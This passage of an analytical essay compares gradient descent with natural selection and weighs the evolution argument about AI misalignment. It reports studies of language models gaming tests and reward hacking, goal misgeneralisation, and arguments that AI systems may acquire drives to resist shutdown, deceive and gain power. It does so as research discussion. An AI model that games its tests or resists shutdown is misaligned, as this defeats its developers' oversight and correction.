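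The same 146 answers increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed tests often. For those two models, the honest answers presumably had more influence than the suspicious reasoning. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more gaming than leaving it in.

This was one small experiment in one coding setting, using supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples rather than full reinforcement learning. Readers asked for a run without the reasoning traces to test whether the traces cause the effect, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable. They don't think the mechanism explains why frontier models game tests today. In a follow-up, Azarbal and others reversed the method by generating answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then reinforcing them under one that is more tolerant of it.

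Someone who knew only that the training rewarded honest answers would have predicted less gaming in all of these models and been wrong about two. A better forecast would have needed the starting model's rate of gaming, the prompts used to generate and to train on the answers, and the accompanying reasoning. Developers have all of this before training starts or can sample it with little effort. They can't sample behaviour in situations they haven't thought of, and knowing the reward doesn't help predict it either.

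## Gradient descent and natural selection compared step by step

When the reward alone doesn't determine what training will produce, researchers often look to natural selection for guidance, because it is one of the few other processes that have built complex behaviour through many small improvements. The comparison is a good one mathematically, since several standard equations for evolving populations are also equations for gradient ascent. But each equation describes a single step and treats the source of new variation and the basis of fitness as given, and the two processes differ most in those respects.

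### Three equations from biology

Selection acts on a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of offspring. A type's fitness is its expected number of offspring. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that belongs to type $i$, and $f_i$ is that type's fitness, then one generation later the share is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j.$$

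This is the discrete replicator equation, as Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, write it. In continuous time, after a change of time scale, it becomes

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Suppose a type with fitness 1 makes up 1% of a population, and everyone else has fitness 0.5. The mean fitness is 0.505, so the better type's share rises to 0.01/0.505 = 0.0198. Its odds double every generation, and it becomes the majority in the seventh. If it had started at one in a million, it would have needed 20 generations. (With these numbers the population would be shrinking, but only the ratio of the fitnesses affects the shares.)

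The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, follows the average of a trait instead of the shares of types:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the trait, $\bar\theta$ is its average, $w$ is a type's fitness divided by the mean fitness, and $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between offspring and their parent. Suppose two types of plant are equally common, one 10 cm tall with a relative fitness of 0.8 and the other 20 cm tall with a relative fitness of 1.2. The covariance is 1, so selection alone raises the average height from 15 cm to 16 cm. If poor soil makes all the offspring 0.5 cm shorter than their parents, the second term is −0.5, and the average rises by only 0.5 cm.

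*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) explains that the Price equation is simply the definition of a change in an average, rearranged. No evidence could therefore refute it, and it makes a prediction only once somebody supplies the fitness values.

Lande's equation, from the 1970s, covers many traits at once:

$$\Delta \bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W.$$

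$\bar z$ is the list of average traits and $\bar W$ is the mean fitness. The selection gradient, $\nabla \ln \bar W$, gives the proportional rise in mean fitness for a small increase in each average trait. $G$ is the genetic covariance matrix, which shows how much inherited variation each trait has and how strongly pairs of traits vary together. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and the selection gradient is 0.1 for the first trait and 0 for the second. The first average rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.08, although the second trait does not affect fitness.

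*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) describes this equation as literally gradient ascent. $G$ acts as the learning rate, except that it is a matrix and the population's variation determines it.

### A policy as a population

Gradient ascent most closely matches natural selection when the policy makes a single choice. As shown in the section on convergence, the gradient for action $i$ of a softmax policy is $\pi_i(r_i - J)$, where $J$ is the average reward. The replicator equation has the same expression for the change in a type's share of the population, but plain gradient ascent applies it to the parameter $\theta_i$. Converting the parameter into a probability introduces a second factor of $\pi_i$, which further slows the growth of a rare action.

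Natural policy gradient removes the extra factor. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to each parameter. For a softmax policy, $F$ has entries $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ on the diagonal and $-\pi_i\pi_j$ elsewhere. Multiplying $F$ by the list of rewards gives, for action $i$,

$$\pi_i r_i - \pi_i \sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - J),$$

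which is the gradient itself. Undoing the multiplication therefore turns the gradient back into the list of rewards. (Strictly, $F$ has no unique inverse, but the solutions differ only by a constant added to every parameter, which leaves a softmax policy unchanged.) A natural gradient step of size $\eta$ just adds $\eta r_i$ to each $\theta_i$, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r_i}$ before rescaling. As the steps become small, this becomes

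$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

That is the replicator equation, with probabilities as population shares and rewards as fitnesses. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) gives the general reason, which is that replicator dynamics are natural gradient ascent on mean fitness, and the natural gradient follows the same path whichever parameters describe the distribution.

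With rewards of 1 and 0.5, the two rules have very different effects on a rare but better action. Time here is the number of small steps multiplied by the step size.

| Starting probability of the better action | Initial growth rate, natural gradient | Initial growth rate, plain gradient | Time to reach 50%, natural | Time to reach 50%, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 8.1% | 4.4 | 13 |
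| 1% | 49.5% | 0.98% | 9.2 | 108 |
| One in a million | 50% | 0.0001% | 28 | 1,000,000 |

Under selection, a rare type grows at the same proportional rate as a common one with the same advantage, whereas under the plain gradient its proportional growth rate shrinks along with its share. Under either rule, a type must exist before it can grow, and a type whose share is one in a million has no members in a population of a thousand.

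Otwinowski and LaMont write the share of type $i$ after selection for time $t$ as $x_i(0)\,e^{t f_i}/Z_t$, where $Z_t$ rescales the shares to add up to 1. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with the reference policy as the starting population and $t = 1/\beta$. So a chatbot that perfectly optimised its penalised reward with $\beta = 0.1$ would resemble a population after ten units of time under selection.

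In this comparison, one policy is a whole population and its possible responses are the organisms. Most people who compare training with evolution have something else in mind, in which the network is an organism and its parameters are the genes:

| | Policy as population | Network as organism |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Actions or responses | Settings of the parameters |
| What a share measures | Probability of a response | Proportion of copies with those settings |
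| Source of new variants | Sampling from the policy | Mutation of the parameters |
| Matching algorithm | Natural policy gradient | Gradient descent with noise, for small mutations |

### What the equivalence results prove

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the main result for the network as organism. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter of one network, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. If this mutation does not raise the loss, the network keeps it. If the loss rises by $\Delta U$, the network keeps the mutation with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$ and otherwise goes back to its old parameters. (This $\beta$ sets how strict the selection is and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

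Whitelam and colleagues found that as the mutations become very small, the network follows gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise that averages out over many runs. If the network never accepts a mutation that increases the loss, it still moves downhill on average, but the average step has the same length however steep the slope. Simulations of shallow and deep networks showed a similar match to gradient descent for mutations of ordinary size.

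Any single run is noisy. Suppose only one parameter affects the loss, with a slope of 1, and take $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\beta = 100$. The learning rate is then 0.00005, so each step moves that parameter about 0.00005 in the direction that lowers the loss and about 0.001 at random. The useful movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random movement grows only with the square root of that number, so the two are equal after 400 steps. Parameters that don't affect the loss keep moving at random.

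The proof requires small mutations, a single network and this particular rule for accepting changes. Whitelam and colleagues say that it does not extend to populations of networks that exchange information, or to methods that also alter a network's structure. The process it describes involves no reproduction or competition between individuals. Grimmer objects that the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics, not population genetics, which makes the result useful to engineers but "scientifically inert" for biologists. The noise also differs from that in ordinary training, which comes from using random batches of data and varies in size and direction as the network's parameters change.

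Frank's result is far more general. It describes any update as

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

The force $f$ is usually the slope of performance, and the metric $M$ rescales it. The bias $b$ covers influences such as momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one. The noise $\xi$ averages to zero. For a population, $M$ is the covariance matrix of the traits, as in Lande's equation. In Newton's method it is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, and in plain gradient descent it is constant. Frank starts from the Price equation and shrinks the population's spread towards a single point, where the equation's regression slopes become derivatives.

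Frank says explicitly that the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. Nearly any learning rule will fit it, so the fact that two processes both fit doesn't show that they produce similar results. Grimmer makes much the same criticism, calling the law "taxonomic rather than generative", and tries to work in the other direction, from evolution to algorithms.

Grimmer starts with a large asexual population and divides it into lineages. Each lineage climbs the fitness gradient at a rate that depends on its internal variance $V_g$ in generation $g$, and it also drifts at random with variance $W_g$. To leading order, the lineages add up to the right population only if

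$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g),$$

where $\mu^2$ is the variance that mutation adds to each trait per generation and $I$ is the identity matrix. If mutation adds 1 unit and the variance inside the lineages stays the same, the drift must also have a variance of 1. If the variance inside them falls by 0.3, the drift must have a variance of 1.3, because variation that disappears from inside the lineages has to show up between them.

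The population can otherwise be divided in any way, and different divisions reproduce stochastic gradient descent, several versions of Newton's method and natural gradient descent. Adam, a very widely used optimiser, breaks the rule because of how it handles momentum, so Grimmer has to alter it. The derivation covers only asexual reproduction, and the familiar algorithms count as simulations of evolution only after someone adds the required noise. The derivation shows that evolution could follow the same path as these methods, but not that an ordinary training run is a case of evolution.

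### Thirty mutated copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried mutation on language models with billions of parameters. At each step they made 30 copies of a model and added random noise to every parameter of each copy. The copies then answered the training questions, always choosing the most likely next token. The original model moved towards the mutations that had scored well and away from those that had scored badly:

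$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n.$$

Here $N$ is 30, $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $Z_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which that copy's score exceeds the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. This method, called evolution strategies (ES), is an unusual form of evolution because no copy survives and every generation starts from a single model. Except that the scores are standardised, the update estimates the gradient of the average reward among the model's near neighbours.

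The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3 and a target of 950, the player could answer 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and gave each the same number of evaluations on training questions. They used one set of hyperparameters for every ES run but tuned them separately for each reinforcement learning run.

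| Base model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning run | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The smallest model almost never produced a correct answer, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce. Qiu and colleagues suggest that mutation avoids this problem because a mutated copy can be better than the original and succeed where the original would not.

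Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did not reproduce the large gap. They compared Qiu and colleagues' ES method with a different implementation of GRPO, training the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown. GRPO reached 56.4% and ES 53.0%, while on a small Llama model GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the disagreement. GRPO's score on the Qwen model was nearly four times as high as in the original paper, so at least part of the original gap probably came from a weak GRPO run.

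Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found ES slightly ahead on a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 78.6% on Countdown against 74.5% for GRPO. The original team has also extended its tests, and according to Cognizant, whose AI lab led the work, the revised paper reports that ES is "competitive" with the best reinforcement learning methods on several mathematics benchmarks. This claim is more modest than the Countdown results suggested, and it fits the later studies better.

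Qiu and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If asked to name a primary colour, for example, the model could earn full reward with "Red" or with any other three characters. GRPO with no KL penalty, or a very small one, sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES earned about as much reward with no KL penalty and showed no such behaviour.

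They offer two explanations. GRPO samples each token at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that happens to earn reward, whereas the mutated copies in ES always choose their most likely token. ES also favours models whose mutated copies score well, and a hack may depend on precise parameter values that mutation would disrupt. Suppose a hack earns 1 when a certain parameter is within 0.001 of one value and 0 otherwise, while an honest answer earns 0.9 over a wide range. If the mutations have a standard deviation of 0.0015, about half of them break the hack, so it earns about 0.5 on average and ES favours the honest answer.

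By the same reasoning, ES does not protect against a hack that survives mutation. A habit of flattering the user might be as robust to mutation as a habit of telling the truth. Qiu and colleagues say they still need direct evidence for their broader account, in which mutation smooths a jagged reward landscape. The follow-up studies concentrate on accuracy and forgetting, so the evidence on reward hacking comes mainly from one task, with four runs at each setting.

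Those studies found large differences between models with similar scores. Hoy and colleagues found that ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times farther than GRPO did. They attribute this to a random walk in directions that hardly affect the task. If each of $d$ parameters follows a random walk for $T$ steps, the squared distance should be about $\alpha^2 dT/N$. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$, and about four billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, close to the 87.28 and 173.00 they measured.

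Researchers disagree about whether the wandering does harm. Abdi and colleagues found that the score of a model trained with ES on an older benchmark kept falling after its Countdown score had levelled off, to about 10% below its best, while the model trained with GRPO stayed steady. When Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in turn, general knowledge scores fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose slightly with GRPO, but ES better preserved the ability to follow instructions. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that large movements need not cause forgetting. They found that a small share of the larger changes accounted for the improvement and the rest contributed little. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting, which is plausible because both other teams trained on only 200 examples per task.

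ES may also narrow a model's behaviour less. In the experiments by Ba and colleagues, GRPO improved models more on average when they had one attempt at each problem, but ES did better when they had 16 or 32. After training on school mathematics with GRPO, models scored below their own starting point at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also proposes using ES to preserve a variety of solutions. These experiments all hold the reward fixed and change only the learning rule, but the resulting models differ in what they forget and how varied their answers are.

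### Variation and credit

A population occupies many points on the fitness landscape at once, while a training run usually has one set of parameters. By Lande's equation, selection has no effect when $G$ is zero because all members of the population are genetically identical, however steep the fitness gradient. Gradient descent can still compute a gradient for a single network and update it. Where two different directions both increase fitness, a population can also split, and the halves may become separate species, whereas a single network can follow only one path.

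Mutation also makes a type's success depend on the fitness of its neighbours on the landscape. Suppose one type leaves 10 offspring, of which mutation kills 40%, and another leaves 8, of which it kills 10%. The second type wins, with 7.2 survivors against 6. At a quarter of the mutation rate, the first would win, with 9 against 7.8. Biologists call this effect survival of the flattest, and experiments with digital organisms have shown it. Grimmer reports that Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) link it to flat minima in machine learning, which are regions where small changes to a network barely affect its loss.

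Natural variation is blind, in that a mutation isn't more likely to occur because it would help. This makes it hard to find the gradient in a network with three billion parameters. Even with perfectly measured scores, the score-weighted average of 30 random mutations has a cosine of only about $\sqrt{30/(3\times10^9)}$, or 0.0001, with the true gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, finds all three billion slopes in one backward pass through the network. Evolution strategies (ES) still succeed, perhaps because only a few directions matter much for any one task.

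Reinforcement learning also has a blind step, though at a different point from evolution's. The policy tries responses without knowing which will earn reward, and the algorithm computes derivatives only afterwards. Like evolution, it therefore has trouble favouring behaviour that never occurs. Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because the data supply the correct next token every time.

The two processes also assign credit differently. An organism lives or dies as a whole, and selection spreads a gene only if the organisms that carry it do better on average. If a useful mutation and a harmful one occur in the same animal, selection acts only on their combined effect. Backpropagation calculates a separate slope for every parameter, so a single step can strengthen a useful parameter and weaken a harmful one.

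GRPO is also coarse in that it gives every token in a response the same weight. If a model writes a muddled paragraph and then the right answer, training reinforces both. Something similar probably happened when Azarbal and colleagues trained models on honest answers and some of the models picked up the suspicious reasoning that preceded those answers.

### Chance, linkage and sex

Chance plays a larger part in evolution than most comparisons suggest. Otwinowski and LaMont note that, in a standard model, a new type with a 1% advantage has a 99% chance of dying out, because its first few carriers may leave no offspring by bad luck. Biologists call such random changes genetic drift. Random batches also add noise to training that can outweigh a small advantage. But a softmax policy never assigns zero probability to a response, so a rare response can in principle come back, whereas an extinct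 type has to arise again by mutation.

A gene can also spread because of neighbouring genes. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 5% occurs on a chromosome already carrying a mutation that lowers it by 2%. The pair has a net advantage of about 3%, so the harmful gene can spread with the useful one, an effect called hitchhiking. In an asexual population, the two stay together until another mutation changes one of them. In a sexual population, recombination can separate them by shuffling the parents' genes, which lets selection act on them in different combinations.

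Gradient descent on one network has no counterpart to recombination. In Otwinowski and LaMont's algorithm, recombination is more efficient than mutation. If a population lies along a narrow ridge, a random mutation will probably land off the ridge, but their form of recombination produces offspring spread out along it. They had to design it specially because ordinary crossover would destroy the correlations between traits. Engineers can also blend two trained networks by averaging their parameters, but this is not part of ordinary training. When Hoy and colleagues blended their ES and GRPO models, they found no sharp drop in accuracy anywhere between the two.

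### Who sets the standard

Designers choose a loss, which usually stays the same throughout a training run, but fitness depends on the rest of the population. Harper and Safyan describe a population that plays rock-paper-scissors. Paper becomes fitter when rock is common, and scissors become fitter when paper is common, so the shares of the three strategies cycle. The replicator equation, which describes how these shares change, does not follow the gradient of any fixed function in this case.

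Selection can even settle on an outcome that is worse for the group. In a species whose males do nothing for their young, a herd of 100 with 10 males and 90 females could raise far more offspring than one with 50 of each. But every calf has one father and one mother, so in the first herd the average male has nine times as many offspring as the average female. Parents that produce more sons therefore have more grandchildren, until the sexes are about equally common.

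Training can have the same feature if designers build it in. A Go program that learns by playing itself faces an opponent that changes as it does, which may be why KataGo kept weaknesses that neither side exploited. GRPO also adds some competition because it compares each response with its group, so it may reinforce a middling answer in a weak group and discourage the same answer in a strong one. But the reward for a given answer does not depend on the other answers.

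For arguments about power-seeking, the most important difference is that natural selection rewards survival and gradient descent doesn't. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies, so it rewards avoiding death, at least until an animal has finished reproducing, even though nobody chose survival as a goal. A network's parameters are still there after every training step, whatever the network does. Gradient descent strengthens or weakens a tendency to resist shutdown only if that tendency changes the training loss. If no training episode involves shutdown, the loss provides no direct pressure either way.

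Such a tendency could still arise indirectly. A policy might learn a goal that staying on would help it achieve, as in Krakovna and Kramar's argument, or imitate the many people in its training text who do not want to die. Developers also keep and copy the models that customers like, which is selection for persistence, though it acts on whole models over months. None of these routes makes survival a built-in target of training the way reproduction is a built-in target of natural selection.

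### Does selection reach an optimum in biology?

People who expect near-optimal AI systems sometimes point to eyes and wings as proof of what a simple process can achieve. The mathematical support for this usually begins with Fisher's theorem. If the fitnesses are constant and types breed true, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_i x_i f_i\,(f_i - \bar f) = \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

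Mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit.

R. A. Fisher published a more general statement in 1930, as the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and biologists argued for decades about what it meant. In the now widely accepted reading, which Price proposed in 1972, the theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes through the separate effects of genes, with the environment, including the rest of the population, held fixed. The total change can be negative, as with the herd that ends up with too many males. So the theorem doesn't prove that selection maximises fitness.

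Sexual reproduction can also stop the fittest genotype from taking over a population. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant do better than people with none, but two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose the relative fitnesses are 1 with one copy, 0.9 with none and 0.2 with two. Selection then brings the variant to 11% of all copies of the gene, where mean fitness is 0.911. If everyone had one copy, mean fitness would be 1, but that can't last because half of their children would inherit either none or two.

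A gene can spread even while harming the organism that carries it. The t haplotype, a cluster of genes in mice, impairs sperm that don't carry it, so it reaches far more than the usual half of a male carrier's offspring. If carriers of both sexes passed a gene to 90% of their offspring, it could spread from rarity even if it cut their fertility by 44%, because 0.9 × 0.56 is slightly more than 0.5.

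Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a broader complaint in their 1979 paper on the spandrels of San Marco, accusing their colleagues of inventing a purpose for every trait and, when one story failed, inventing another. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where arches meet under a dome. The ones in Venice hold mosaics that fit them beautifully, but the builders did not put up the arches to make room for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin wanted more attention paid to drift, by-products and the limits that an animal's body plan places on what can evolve.

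Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project is the most ambitious defence of optimisation. As Grimmer summarises it, Grafen uses the Price equation to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their fitness. An organism can act this way without having fitness as an aim, just as a policy can score near the maximum without aiming at its score. The result depends on what Grafen assumes about the available options and how traits pass to offspring.

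In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal only if its traits work together towards the same end. Genes like the t haplotype can undermine this unity because they benefit from effects that harm the rest of the genome. Gradient descent comes closer to unity because it updates every parameter using the slope of the same loss.

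## What human evolution implies about trained AI

Many people who compare training with evolution are making a simple argument. Natural selection built human minds, but those minds do not aim at what it selected for. If gradient descent works in a similar way, the networks it produces may not aim at their training objective either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the best-known version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title of chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", is also its conclusion. In outline:

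1. Natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, reproductive fitness.
2. Humans do not aim at fitness. They want sex, good food, friendship and much else, and they use contraception.
3. Gradient descent also shapes a system by a single standard, the training objective.
4. So training an AI on an objective does not give it the aim of achieving that objective.

The second step comes from evolutionary psychology. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the field's founders, wrote in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations rather than maximise fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of its effects in earlier generations. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and it now leads people to diet cola, which has almost no energy in it. Someone who aimed at fitness would behave very differently. A man might, for example, try to donate to every sperm bank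 in the country.

In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that selection works through actual consequences, whereas a brain that aims at fitness has to imagine them, which takes difficult abstract reasoning. For example, inclusive fitness counts shared variation within a breeding population, which makes a sister one-half related. Counting all shared genes would make a chimpanzee 95% related. People first thought of natural selection less than two centuries ago.

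This argument implies that AIs won't aim at reward, so anyone who accepts it should doubt that they will try to seize control of their own reward. Turner uses the argument this way. Yudkowsky and Soares worry instead about very capable systems with aims that nobody chose.

### Did evolution select for fitness?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the first premise. On this view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait in a particular environment. Selection targets the traits themselves, and the targeted traits keep changing. For example, some bacteria make a poison and carry the antidote. The poison is useful while neighbouring bacteria are vulnerable, but once they carry the antidote too, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that have stopped making it.

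Engineers who train an image classifier select throughout training for classifying pictures the way they want. The post concludes that, if the analogy with evolution holds, AIs should be much more likely than humans to do what they were selected to do.

Defenders of the argument can describe the changing targets as one fixed target. Selection for long fur in a cold place and short fur in a warm one is also selection for the rule "long fur if it's cold, short fur otherwise". Some animals do follow such a rule, growing a thicker coat for the winter. Selection for all such rules together is selection for fitness. Animals don't carry the complete set because a bigger brain or a longer list of rules has drawbacks of its own. Similarly, a Go program that is always rewarded for winning learns a tactic, then drops it when its opponents learn the defence.

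I don't think it matters much which description is better, because a constant standard doesn't ensure that an agent learns to pursue it. In CoinRun, the agent was always rewarded for reaching the coin, but it learned to move right instead.

The post also points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception, by abstaining, by nursing for longer and sometimes by killing infants. It therefore objects to the usual story, in which wanting sex reliably led to children until modern technology separated the two. So humans are not a clean example of a policy that did perfectly in training and then failed in a new situation.

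### Eight billion people

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the second premise. Selection spreads traits, regardless of which molecule encodes them. If it favoured copies of the molecule for their own sake, animals would fill their cells with extra DNA, which would burden them very little. A woman who hopes for grandchildren who resemble her therefore wants roughly what selection favours, even if she has never heard of genes. According to the post, most people want something like this, so humans are at least partly aligned with the task of passing on their genes.

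It also suggests, more speculatively, that a species that cared more about reproduction might have ended up with fewer members, because people's other interests led to industry and a population explosion.

A reader replied that nobody could measure this, whereas births are easy to count, and that humans clearly do much better than chance but much worse than they could. Population size is also the wrong measure, because selection compares types within a population. If every family doubles in size, no type gains on any other. A couple who could raise six children but choose to have two have a third of the children they could, however large the population is.

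Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard you would apply to an AI. You would probably call an AI misaligned if it had the same relationship to its training signal as humans have to genetic fitness. But a company that wanted its software to make money and got a third of the possible profit might be happy, provided the software did nothing terrible otherwise.

### Evolution did not train brains

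The third premise, that the two processes are similar enough, is harder to defend. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay on counting arguments, has argued that evolution shaped people's learning machinery and reward circuits, and that each person's brain then learned its adult values from experience. Rough arithmetic supports this. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, so genes cannot set each connection individually the way gradient descent sets each parameter of a network.

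*The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that engineers would probably fail to give a network a precise aim if they could choose only its architecture and training settings, not what it learned from. Evolution was more or less in this position, but people who train AI also control what it learns from.

Another reason humans missed their objective is that our ancestors didn't know what it was. A reward circuit can only strengthen thoughts that somebody has, and no ancestor ever thought "this will raise my inclusive fitness". This reason doesn't apply to a language model, which already has information about reward and about what developers want, so training can strengthen thoughts about either. But that information doesn't determine which thoughts training will strengthen. The late o3 checkpoint, for example, tended to follow its predictions of the grader's preferences.

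Once learning within a lifetime comes into the picture, there are two ways to match the parts of human history with the parts of AI training, and they give different diagnoses of contraception:

| | Evolution as the training run | A lifetime as the training run |
|---|---|---|
| What does the optimising | Selection over many generations | Learning in one brain |
| What plays the part of reward | Number of offspring | Signals from the brain's reward circuits |
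| What plays the part of the designers' goal | Number of offspring | Number of offspring |
| What contraception illustrates | Goal misgeneralisation | Specification gaming |

In the right-hand column's diagnosis, people who use contraception still get the reward their brains give for sex, and the fault is in that reward because it doesn't depend on having a child. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* leans towards this diagnosis, suggesting that humans are better aligned on the inner side than the outer. An engineer who believed the first diagnosis would worry about how networks generalise, while one who believed the second would start by fixing the reward.

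A brain learns by prediction and by reward, as a language model does, so it is a closer match for a language model than natural selection is. But engineers can choose any reward they can compute, whereas people can't choose what their reward circuits respond to. In this respect engineers are more like animal breeders, who choose which traits to breed for.

### Dogs as a precedent

Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what surroundings they live in, and can change either if they don't like the results. They have selected dogs for good behaviour around people, not for fitness in every possible environment. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes this selection as harsh, since a dog that attacks a person usually dies or at least doesn't breed. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals because their breeders wanted them to be.

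If training is like breeding, the relevant question is how closely dogs match what their breeders wanted, not whether dogs aim at fitness. On the whole, they match it fairly well, and gradient descent should be more precise than breeding.

But choosing the standard doesn't prevent side effects. Breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Breeders also never had to find out what a dog would do with much greater abilities. A friendly dog that became far more intelligent than any human might serve its owners loyally, or it might replace them with people who throw a ball all day. Both behaviours are consistent with everything breeders selected for. A more precise training method doesn't remove this underdetermination.

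### How much of the first conclusion is left

People use the evolution argument to support claims of very different strength. A weaker claim is that an AI's behaviour may drift some unknown distance from its objective when circumstances change. A stronger one is that a very capable AI will, by default, depart from its objective disastrously. Yudkowsky's account of human history suggests the stronger claim. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes a passage in which he writes that humans broke with fitness some time after they took up farming, during a fast burst of new technology that included contraception.

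Critics answer that humans still have much the same drives as before. An ancient audience hearing how people wiped out smallpox wouldn't have followed the details, but would have cheered, because they hated disease too. Defenders reply that this is what worries them, since the same hatred of disease led to nothing like a vaccination campaign in the Stone Age. Drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't specify any particular behaviour, so people reason about how to satisfy them, and the answer can change abruptly when the facts change.

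Both accounts seem right to me. The critics show that human values have been fairly stable, and the defenders show that stable values can produce very new behaviour. Neither account gives a reason to expect that designers would find the new behaviour disastrous. That depends on what the values are, and humans are a single case whose values came from a process very different from AI training.

So the argument doesn't establish its fourth step as a general rule. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts a weaker version, that a process can select for some criterion and produce something with goals other than fulfilling it. As one reader pointed out, this version doesn't really need evolution, because you can't tell from a low loss how a network achieves it. The experiments with coins, keys and coloured gems show the same thing in networks trained by gradient descent, which makes them better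 evidence about AI, though their agents are very simple.

Humans created their own new situation by inventing contraceptives, whereas in those experiments the researchers had to move the coin. A capable AI can create a situation in which pursuing its aims no longer serves its training objective, so testers may see no problem until the AI is able to cause one. People also learned what evolution had been selecting for, and hardly anyone adopted it as a goal. Even biologists who understand inclusive fitness do not try to have as many children as possible. An AI that comes to understand its designers' intentions late in training, when its aims are already fairly fixed, may likewise see no reason to adopt them. Both outcomes are possible, but we can't estimate how likely they are from one species.

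### From a missed objective to a will to survive

Evolution also made animals that fight to stay alive, and some people expect AI systems to end up the same way. People who expect this often also argue that a mind won't aim at what the process that shaped it was selecting for. That seems to be in tension with expecting the mind to acquire traits that help it persist and spread. Both are true of humans, because the fear of death helped people have children without their having to think about fitness. A training run has no such built-in reward for persistence, so the expectation that AI systems will fight to stay alive depends on some other source of selection.

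*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, starts from the fact that natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever there is variation, some form of inheritance, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. Companies make many different models, build new ones out of old ones, and drop those that don't sell. Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI agents, and that the agents that spread best will be those that gain power and deceive when it helps them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument as the claim that natural selection would give AIs instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resource accumulation.

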